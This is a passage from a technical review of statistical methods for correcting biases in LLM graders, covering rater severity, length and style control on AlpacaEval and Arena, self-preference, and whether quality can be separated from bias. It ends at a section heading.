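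With several human and LLM graders, the framework uses a hierarchical model. Each grader's effect is assumed to come from a distribution for its group, one for people and one for LLMs. This pulls the estimate for a grader with few scores towards the group average. Suppose graders in a group typically differ by 0.5 points and individual scores vary by 1 point. If a grader scores five answers one point lower than an average grader in the group would, the grader's estimated severity is 0.56 points above the group average. With the same gap over 100 answers, the estimate would be 0.96 points.

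The evaluator also has to check what a grader effect of zero means in such a regression. In the example with one researcher and one LLM grader, zero lies halfway between the two. If the LLM grader scores 0.8 units lower than the researcher, removing both grader effects leaves the result 0.4 units below the researcher's standard. To report scores on the human scale, the evaluator has to predict from the regression what the human grader would have given.

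The regression can also show why graders disagree. In another example, Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was below zero, which normally suggests the graders are unreliable. Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated effect, simulated the scores again and found much higher agreement, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity, which an evaluator can correct.

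All the examples use simulated data, so they show only that the regression can describe patterns the researchers built in. They don't establish how large such effects are in real graders or whether the adjusted scores come closer to expert judgement.

### An audit of twelve graders

Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 provides real measurements from 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, and 1,400 English essays from an older public data set called ASAP. Twelve graders from four providers each scored every essay three times, except for one grader that became unavailable before the English part. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, preregistered his hypotheses (fixed them before collecting the data), although only his own records show when he did so.

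The LLM graders differed widely in severity. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3-70B scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a range of 219 points. Yet every grader's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would have shown little difference between them. On the English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the score range, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient LLM graders was 15% to 33% of that range.

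Graders do not always differ widely in severity. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch study published as a conference paper in April 2026, reports that an LLM matched a human expert's overall severity on an English writing assessment. This is a different paper from the earlier comparison of remedies with the same title.

Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Average ENEM scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 points from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The other three version changes that Sunkavalli tested moved the average by 19 to 71 points. If an evaluator changed grader versions halfway through a study, shifts of this size could look like a real change in the tested models.

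Repeating the same call made scores more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the twelve graders met the study's consistency standard with one call, and the other three met it with two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, the best grader's error was at least as large as the typical gap between two trained people's scores.

Halo is the tendency for one overall impression to influence separate sub-scores, such as those for grammar and argument. The preregistered test found slightly more halo in the LLM graders than in trained people, but the two groups graded different essays with different rubrics. When Sunkavalli later compared LLM and human graders on the same essays and criteria, no LLM grader showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. He considers the question unresolved. In another test, asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the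 halo.

Halo also affects the Rasch model, which treats an essay's five sub-scores as separate pieces of evidence and so understates uncertainty if they mostly repeat one impression. Sunkavalli found strong signs of this overlap, so he checked the model's conclusions against raw averages and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole essays.

An additional analysis, not preregistered, measured how much correcting for severity reduces error. Without correction, the graders' typical error on ENEM was 191 points. Subtracting each grader's average difference from the human reference reduced it to 167 points when 10 essays had human scores, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100. A linear adjustment, which also stretches or compresses the scale, reduced it to 154, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Most of the gain came from the first 10 human-scored essays. Most of the error remained because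 the graders also disagreed with the reference about individual essays.

The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was much larger. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged by the human scores. A correction based on 100 anchors reduced wrongly failed essays to 10% but increased wrongly passed ones to 16%. Total errors fell from 57% to 26%, which is still too many for the grader to make these decisions alone.

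These figures describe how LLMs grade students' essays, and their severity may differ on answers written by AI systems. The ENEM reference scores came from practice websites, with no record of who gave them. The claim that 11 of the 12 graders were too strict depends on those scores, but the 219-point range does not.

### When one severity number is not enough

A severity number describes a grader well only if the grader is about equally strict on everything it scores. Suppose a grader is 0.6 points too strict on coding answers and 0.2 points too generous on essays. If three quarters of the anchor answers are code and the rest are essays, its average severity is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. The evaluator uses this figure to correct the score of a model that was tested only on essays. The model deserved 3.5 and received 3.7, so adding 0.4 raises its score to 4.1 and triples the error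 from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

This is an example of misfit, meaning the scores don't follow the pattern the model assumes. To detect it, the evaluator compares each score with the one the model predicted. The usual statistics, called infit and outfit, average the squared differences after adjusting for the random variation the model predicts. A value near 1 means the grader varies about as much as expected. As a rule of thumb, evaluators often flag graders above 1.5 as too erratic and those below 0.5 as too predictable. The evaluator can't tell the cause from a high value alone, and still has to break down the differences by topic, criterion and quality.

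In the audit, severity seemed to depend on the quality of the essay. The LLM graders scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human reference on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern comes from errors in the human scores, because an essay is more likely to be in the top fifth if the human rater was too generous. Sunkavalli therefore grouped the English essays by one person's scores and compared the LLM graders' scores with a second person's. In two of the four sets, all 11 graders were still relatively generous to weak essays and strict on strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite.

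Sachdeva and Boudol gave every grader a separate severity adjustment for each of the ten questions, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine graders were more likely to label a comment as hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but most were less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A single severity adjustment for each grader would average these opposite tendencies. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of people and of LLM graders agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of LLM graders called it genocidal.

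The graders' severity also depended on whom a comment targeted. All nine were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted, while most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. Using one correction for all comments would leave these differences in the scores.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues examined the variation in ratings that remains after the Rasch model accounts for severity. They used 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 small open LLM graders had rated on four criteria. They fitted the model separately to the human and LLM ratings, then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion fell from the model's predictions.

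The two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the human experts and the seven largest LLM graders. But the sizes of the remaining errors had a correlation of 0.09 in both comparisons, so people and LLMs had trouble with different cases. LLM graders had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had more trouble judging coherence. Giving each grader its own severity on each criterion raised the correlation between error sizes only to 0.12, so more detailed severity adjustments would not have fixed most of the mismatch. The LLM graders were all small, however, and stronger ones might behave differently.

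*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) extends the standard Rasch model, which assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Their model estimates how much each rater's severity varies from one subject to the next, and allows a score to depend on whom the rater judged just before. Such models need more data per grader. When graders have few answers in common, it may be safer to estimate severity separately for two or three broad types of task and report results by type.

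### Errors and disagreement in human labels

A severity correction based on anchor answers depends on how strict the person who scored them was. Suppose a strict expert gives the 50 anchor answers an average of 3.2, and the panel gives them 4.2. If an equally qualified colleague would have given them 3.6, the panel is either 1.0 or 0.6 points too generous, depending on whose standard the evaluator uses.

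*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the Rasch approach to the human raters. If the experts score some of the same answers, the model can separate the quality of the answers from the experts' severity and put both experts on one scale. It can't determine whose standard is right. The evaluator has to decide that, for example by defining the target quantity as the average score a specified group of experts would give.

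Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also consider centrality, a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose an expert gives a 2 to answers that deserve a 1, and a 4 to those that deserve a 5. The two errors cancel in the average, so the expert's severity looks normal, but the gap between good and bad answers shrinks from four points to two. If the evaluator used these scores as anchors, an accurate LLM grader would seem too harsh on weak answers and too generous to strong ones.

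High agreement between experts does not rule out such errors, because two experts who both avoid the ends of the scale will agree well. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, agreement statistics can't establish how much error raters make or what kind.

Experts can also disagree without either being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which more than one rating is defensible, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic when that depends on cultural context. Raters usually have to choose one option even if they consider several reasonable, and people and LLM graders may make that choice differently.

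For example, suppose 30% of comments are clearly toxic, 30% are clearly not, and either label is reasonable for the other 40%. People and an LLM grader agree about which comments belong in each group. When people have to choose, they call a quarter of the ambiguous comments toxic, which brings their toxic labels to 40% of all comments. The LLM grader calls three quarters of them toxic, which brings its toxic labels to 60%. A severity model would treat the 20-point gap as grader bias, although the two differ only in how they resolve ambiguous cases.

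Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial LLMs as graders of toxicity. The usual validation methods selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several defensible ratings. The researchers warn that the problem also affects prediction-powered inference, because it treats each human label as the correct answer.

The Rasch model allows raters to differ in severity but assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality. The model by Guerdan and colleagues allows an answer to have several defensible ratings but assumes that all raters are equally prone to error.

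An evaluator can investigate both explanations by asking raters to mark every score they would accept on a sample of answers. If one rater would accept 2 or 3 and another 3 or 4, they apply different standards, and a severity adjustment is appropriate. If both would accept anything from 2 to 4, they share a standard, and an adjustment would remove a difference that isn't an error. In the toxicity example, the evaluator could instead report that 30% of comments are clearly toxic and that up to 70% could reasonably count as toxic.

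## Regressing out length, style and self-preference

A severity adjustment moves all of a grader's scores on a task in the same direction. A preference for long answers, heavy formatting or the grader's own model family changes only some scores, by an amount that depends on the answer. Evaluators can add length, formatting or model family to a regression of the verdicts, much as they add a position term, and then predict the verdicts with its effect removed. This is as easy to calculate as a position correction but harder to interpret, because shortening an answer usually changes what it says, while swapping the order of two answers leaves both intact.

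### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known case is AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that resemble what people asked an early chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A grader built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for the grader's bias towards longer ones, because people in their data had a similar preference. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' win rates by making them write more.

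Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. (Yann Dubois, the first author, is not the Dubois of *Skewed Score*.) They fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds that the tested model wins = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the general difference in quality between the tested model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for the fact that the baseline finds some instructions harder than others. The length term is

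φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the regression estimates it separately for each tested model. Because tanh flattens out as it approaches 1, each further increase in length has less effect. When an answer is longer by one standard deviation, tanh is 0.76, and at two standard deviations it is 0.96.

Suppose that on one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2, φ is 0.8, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The log-odds of winning are −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41, which is a 60% chance. Setting the length difference to zero leaves log-odds of −0.2, which is a 45% chance. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these zero-difference predictions over all 805 instructions. As with a raw win rate, the baseline scores 50% against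 itself, and swapping the two models turns 45% into 55%.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game by changing the length of answers. Measured against its own standard answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a raw win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail, but its corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 2.1's corrected rate still rose from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the detailed one. Some of the remaining difference may reflect better answers, since a detailed answer can contain useful information that a concise one leaves out.

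The correction also changed the order of the models. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. This put it just ahead of Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, which gave answers more than twice as long and fell from 33.2% to 29.7%.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters also tend to choose longer answers, so a closer match with their ranking cannot show that length deserves no credit.

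Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for questions where the tested model's answer was longer and one for questions where it was shorter. The length-normalised win rate is the win rate divided by a function of the average length difference.

| Score | Correlation with Arena | Variation between concise, standard and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
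|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column measures an attack on the correction. The attacker cuts GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lose, and a naive regression attributes the losses to their length and predicts that the model would do well with answers of normal length. This raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the model term explains poor performance first. The penalty reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The length-balanced rate was far more vulnerable, probably because only intact answers can be longer than the baseline's, so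 a few good ones can determine half the score.

Researchers soon used the corrected win rate to promote training methods. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reported that its method raised the score of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 22.92% to 51.66%. Taken literally, the higher score means that the grader would prefer this small model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's slightly more than half the time if they were equally long. A length correction does not account for other traits that please the grader and that developers can train into a model. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of such training methods, found that LLM graders' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. AlpacaEval's baseline and grader are now several generations old, so the benchmark matters mainly for its method.

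### Style control on Arena

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) turns its visitors' votes into scores using a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that chatbot A beats chatbot B equal the difference between their quality parameters. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran the leaderboard, added four covariates to this model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

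log-odds that A wins = quality of A − quality of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

Each style difference is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two counts and then put on a common scale. Before scaling, 40 tokens (word fragments) versus 20 gives a difference of 0.33, but 520 versus 500 gives only 0.02.

| Covariates in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
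|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four covariates in the regression, one unit of extra length raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. Length has a far larger effect than formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient absorbed part of the effect of length. The length coefficient can likewise absorb the effect of any omitted variable that correlates with length.

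Style control moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In LMSYS's results, Llama-3.1-405B stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS counted it among the models that rose substantially.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later also controlled for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which an LLM rated on five levels from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. When a user has asked for insults, removing the effect of tone penalises a model for following instructions.

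According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still uses the Bradley–Terry model, with added features for style control. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. In August 2025, however, it returned the search ranking to the ordinary model by default because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A competing leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also uses style control.

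### When length is part of the quality

Suppose a grader has no length bias and rewards only completeness. On 400 of 800 questions, the tested model gives longer answers that cover points the baseline misses, and it wins 80% of the comparisons. On the other 400, the two models' answers cover the same points at the same length, and each model wins half. The tested model's overall win rate of 65% is accurate. But a regression on length predicts a win rate of 50% at equal lengths, so the correction removes a real advantage of 15 points.

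Suppose instead that the extra length is only padding, and that the grader likes padding. The lengths and verdicts are the same as before, so the corrected score is again 50%, but this time it is right. An evaluator can't tell the two cases apart from the verdicts, which is the problem Xu and colleagues' proof describes. If the longer answers are somewhat more complete and the grader also overvalues length, the deserved figure is between 50% and 65%, provided the extra length does no harm. An evaluator who can't narrow this range can report both figures.

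A length correction can even go in the wrong direction. The five 2026 LLM graders that Lukassen and colleagues tested all marked padded answers down. But if such a grader compares models whose longer answers are also more complete, longer answers may still win more often, and the regression will estimate a positive length effect. The correction will then lower a thorough model's score, even though the grader is biased against length.

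Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, meaning a step through which the choice of model affects the verdict. Some models write more, and the grader favours longer answers. A regression can remove this effect correctly only if it accounts for everything else that affects both length and the verdict. LMSYS's regression, for example, does not account for step-by-step explanation, which LMSYS notes can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. LMSYS therefore calls its analysis observational, and planned to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

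Length-Controlled AlpacaEval's adjusted score estimates what the grader would prefer if the answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that wanting this comparison is a simplifying assumption. LMSYS goes further and expects its adjusted score to be "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". The regression supports this only to the extent that style and substance are unrelated among answers from the same model.

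Whether a preference for length is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. People's taste for long answers belongs in Arena's score if the score is supposed to predict which answers they choose, but it is a bias if the score is supposed to measure correctness. An LLM grader that stands in for people is biased only to the extent that its preference differs from theirs. Suppose its length coefficient is 0.60 and people's is 0.25 on the same scale. To predict people's votes, the evaluator should remove only the excess of 0.35 per unit of length. Setting the length difference to zero removes the full 0.60, so the score matches people's votes less closely than it could.

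### Separating self-preference from deserved praise

Self-preference raises the same difficulty. Developers often choose the strongest available model as a grader, and its own answers may well be the best.

Comparing several graders removes some of this ambiguity. Dubois and colleagues had three LLMs grade the same models against GPT-4 Turbo, with length controlled. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%, a gap of 12.8 points. But Mistral Large also scored the other three models about seven points higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only about six points of the gap are specific to its own answers. The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus leaves about eight and a half points. All three graders still ranked the models in the same order.

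The calculation treats GPT-4 Turbo as a neutral reference, although the baseline answers it judged were its own. A grader may also rate its own answers higher because of real strengths that other graders miss. Questions with checkable answers make it possible to separate such strengths from self-preference more reliably.

Suppose a grader compares answers from its own model family with a rival's on 1,000 math questions with known solutions, and picks its own family's answer 65% of the time.

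| Which answer is correct | Questions | Grader prefers its own family's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own family's | 300 | 270 (90%) |
| Only the rival's | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Both or neither | 600 | 360 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 (65%) |

The grader chooses the wrong answer 10% of the time when the rival's is wrong, but 20% of the time when its own family's is wrong. The three rates at which it chooses its own family's answer, 90%, 20% and 60%, are 2.20, −1.39 and 0.41 in log-odds. A correctness effect of 1.79 in either direction plus a constant family effect of 0.41 reproduces all three. Without the family effect, the rates would be 86%, 14% and 50%, and the grader would choose its own family's answers on 571 questions, or 57%. Of the 15 points above an even split, about seven therefore reflect better answers and eight reflect self-preference.

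A regression could not make this division without the correctness labels, and even with them it accounts only for correctness. When both answers are correct, the family's answer may be easier to follow, and the grader may be right to prefer it. If clarity also matters for the evaluation, people who don't know which model wrote each answer need to rate it too.

Human votes can contain a similar effect. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It found that voters favoured the model on the left, and also favoured models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a covariate for each effect. However, a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a related model started, and the same-organisation covariate removes that advantage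 along with any that comes merely from a familiar style.

### Estimating several biases together

Biases can overlap, because models from the grader's own family may also write longer answers or appear more often in the favoured slot. An evaluator who corrects for each bias separately may then remove the same advantage twice. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate the biases jointly. They model the log-odds that A beats B as the difference in quality plus terms for position, length and the grader's affinity for each model's family. They combine these comparisons with single-answer ratings, giving the two kinds of data equal weight. A many-facet Rasch model adjusts the ratings for rater severity.

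They applied the model to GPT-4's verdicts on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. The last column of the table converts each estimate into its effect on an otherwise even contest.

| Term | Estimate | Printed 95% interval | Effect on an even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | The first answer wins 46% |
| Length | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | An answer one standard deviation longer wins 54% |
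| Same family | +0.411 | None | The own-family answer wins 60% |

The corrected ranking of the models had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.80 with the ranking from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which means that roughly one pair of models in ten changed order. Katoch and colleagues conclude that the biases are significant and that correcting them recovers information that more data of the same kind could not provide.

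The published figures support only part of this conclusion. The length interval excludes zero, but the printed position interval includes it, possibly because of a misprint. If its upper end were −0.076, the interval would be centred on its estimate, as intervals of this kind normally are, and the position bias would be significant.

The largest estimate, for the same family, has no interval, so readers cannot tell how much of it could be chance. It may also not be identifiable from these data. If GPT-4 is the only LLM grader, every model from its family receives the same bonus in every comparison, and the verdicts look exactly as they would if those models were better. Katoch and colleagues report that sensitivity to position varied across judges, which implies more than one judge, but they don't say whether any came from a different family. Without such a grader or independent labels, the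 split between quality and favouritism depends on the penalty that their fitting method places on large coefficients.

Katoch and colleagues also report that models affiliated with a provider moved up the most after the correction, which is puzzling because removing a bonus of 0.411 should lower the scores of the models that received it. The position and length adjustments might explain this if they were large enough. Claude-v1, for instance, appeared in the second slot far more often than in the first, while Llama-13B appeared mostly in the first. But the paper does not break down the change in each model's score by bias.

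A correlation of 0.80 shows that the correction changed the ranking, but not that it improved it. Katoch and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of 30 models whose true order was known, and it recovered that order from fewer comparisons than simple averages did. But they chose which biases the simulation contained. On MT-Bench they did not check the corrected order against trusted labels, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated such corrected scores at scale. To check the correction, an evaluator could start with the pairs of models that changed places and ask people to compare their answers at the original lengths, without knowing which model wrote which.

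## Testing whether quality and bias can be separated

Regression software always reports a coefficient for a length or family term, even when the verdicts contain no information about that term's effect. Before using the adjusted scores, an evaluator needs to know whether the coefficient came from the data or from an assumption in the software. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues settled this question with a proof for one very common design, and they also provided a test that evaluators can run on their own data.

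### Two explanations for the same verdicts

The design is a Bradley–Terry model in which each answer has its own quality, with an added term for a covariate:

log-odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B + c × (covariate of A − covariate of B)

The coefficient c measures the grader's bias. Suppose the covariate is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and the grader prefers elaborate answer A to terse answer B 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1.

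| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Bias c | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| The grader likes elaborate answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 1 |

The same trade works for any number of answers. Choose any number δ, add δ times the covariate to every answer's quality, and subtract δ from c. The log-odds become

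(quality of A + δ × covariate of A) − (quality of B + δ × covariate of B) + (c − δ) × (covariate of A − covariate of B)

All the terms with δ cancel, so every predicted verdict stays the same. They cancel within each comparison, so adding more comparisons cannot prevent it. The verdicts determine only each answer's apparent quality, which is its real quality plus c times its covariate.

Xu and colleagues say this would not surprise a psychometrician. They complain that people who correct LLM graders report the coefficient as if it were a finding from the data.

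### How the software chooses

The software prints a single answer because it includes a prior, a built-in preference for small values of the qualities and of c. If there are enough verdicts to pin down the apparent qualities, the estimate is

c = N × covariance(apparent quality, covariate) / (N × variance(covariate) + r)

N is the number of answers, and r is a software setting for how strongly the prior pulls c towards zero compared with how strongly it pulls the qualities. For the two answers above, the covariance and the variance are both 0.25. With r = 0.1, c is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. That leaves a quality gap of 0.17, so the "debiased" chance that A wins is 54%. With r = 1 and the same verdicts, c is 0.33 and the chance is 66%.

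With more answers this setting matters less, but the correction still assumes, in effect, that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones. Suppose 15 of 30 answers are elaborate, and their apparent quality is one unit higher on average. With r = 0.1, the formula gives c = 7.5/7.6 = 0.99, so it attributes almost the whole gap to bias. Estimating the prior's strength from the data doesn't help, because every split of the gap between quality and bias fits the verdicts equally well.

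### Checking for a flat likelihood

An evaluator can check for this problem with a profile likelihood. The evaluator fixes c at several values in turn, finds the best-fitting qualities and position term for each, and compares how well the model fits to see whether some values of c fit better than others. Fit is measured as a log-likelihood, in nats. A gain of one nat means the observed verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable under the model, and a 95% interval for c usually includes every value whose fit is within about 1.9 nats of the best.

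Xu and colleagues ran this check on 48 sets of verdicts from four open-weight graders. Moving c by up to one unit in either direction changed the fit by 0.0000 nats in all 48. The largest sets had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, but gave no more information about c.

The software has to refit the qualities for each value of c. An earlier version of the test kept them fixed and reported a large drop in fit, which wrongly suggested that the data contained information about c.

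A quicker check is to compute the rank of the design matrix, the table with one row for each comparison and one column for each unknown. With 30 answers there are 32 unknowns (30 qualities, c and the position term), but the rank was only 30, so two combinations of the unknowns remain undetermined. One is harmless, because adding the same number to every quality leaves the differences between them unchanged. The other is a change in the qualities that offsets a change in the bias, so the comparisons can't separate the two.

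### When the covariate varies

Position escapes the proof because swapping two answers changes the covariate but not their quality.

Length can also vary while the quality term stays fixed if that term describes a tested model instead of a single answer, as in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on prompts where its answer is one unit longer than the baseline's, and 40% where it is one unit shorter. If the model has one quality for all prompts, only a length coefficient of 0.41 and a quality difference of zero fit both rates, so the likelihood is no longer flat.

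However, this information comes from assuming that the model is equally good on both groups of prompts, which is false if it writes longer answers to the prompts it handles best. Giving each answer its own quality parameter would remove that assumption and make the likelihood flat again. A curved likelihood therefore shows only that the data are enough to estimate how length is associated with winning, not that the grader is biased.

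### A same-family term from one grader

With a single grader, a tested model belongs to the grader's family either in every comparison or in none, so the proof applies with models in place of answers.

The joint MT-Bench model of Katoch and colleagues has a same-family term, with a published value of +0.411. If GPT-4 gave all the verdicts behind the model, a value of −1, meaning that GPT-4 is biased against its own family, would fit them equally well as long as the quality of each GPT model was raised by 1.411.

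Graders from other families can supply the information needed to separate quality from bias. Suppose a GPT grader prefers a GPT model to a Claude model in 70% of comparisons, a Claude grader does so in 45%, and a grader from a third family does so in 60%. In log-odds, these rates are 0.85, −0.20 and 0.41. If the third grader is neutral, the GPT model's real advantage is 0.41, the GPT grader adds 0.44 in favor of its own family, and the Claude grader adds 0.61 in favor of its own.

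Without the third grader, the evaluator has two equations and three unknowns. They could assume that both graders favour their own families equally, which gives a real advantage of 0.32 and a self-preference of 0.52. If the graders differ in some other way, such as one being better at checking code, both calculations count that difference as favouritism.

### When the assumption is close enough

A correction can still help when nobody can verify its assumption. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the benefit fell steadily as the correlation between quality and the covariate rose, and eventually became a loss. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, and was lowest when the bias was weak or there were few answers. Correcting a weak bias gains little, so removing even a small amount of real quality along with it does more harm than good.

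The crossing point depends too much on the setting to serve as a threshold. An evaluator also can't calculate the correlation between quality and length without trusted labels.

Tests on existing benchmarks gave mixed results. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better. Correcting for length lowered recall, the share of the best answers ranked at the top, from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, recall fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Nectar's reference ranking came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail, so some of that drop may only reflect less agreement with another biased grader.

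The correction helped on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficial appeal. In the Neighbor part, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. Agreement rose from 63% to 80% in another adversarial part and barely changed on ordinary pairs, from 94% to 93%.

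These gains confirm that length misled GPT-4o-mini on these pairs, but they don't show that a correction without labels would have found the right adjustment. The regression learned from the human labels how far to discount length, so it did not have to rely on the prior. And because the longer answer was better in only 13% of the Neighbor pairs, always choosing the shorter one would have been right about 87% of the time without any grader.

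### Fifteen graders and answers of known quality

The study's main benchmark makes the assumption true by design. Each answer describes the Moon in six statements, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half the answers also contain clauses that sound authoritative but add no information, and whether an answer has them is almost uncorrelated with its quality. In each set of 30 answers, five are entirely correct, and the grader's comparisons should rank those five at the top.

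| Grader | Sets of answers | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1–3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
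| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheap graders. The gains are statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, because the study's test cannot reach significance with five sets or fewer. DeepSeek-Coder barely distinguished true statements from false ones, so its scores contained no useful ranking for the correction to recover.

The seven perfect scores do not establish that the graders are unbiased. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each graded only one set, and Xu and colleagues warn that such results mean only that no bias appeared in a small sample. The task may also be too easy to expose a mild bias in a strong grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the five best answers perfectly, yet its estimated preference for elaborate answers was +0.46, about half of GPT-4o-mini's.

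Correcting a grader that doesn't need it lowers its recall. Recall fell by 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, and from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated grader with no bias.

The statistical method mattered less than the assumption. Averaged over the five biased graders, recall was 0.61 without correction and 0.85 with it. Regressing the raw quality estimates on the covariate and keeping the residuals also gave 0.85. Presenting the answers in both orders and taking the majority verdict left recall at 0.61, because swapping the order doesn't correct a bias toward elaborate answers.

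### Showing the same content at two lengths

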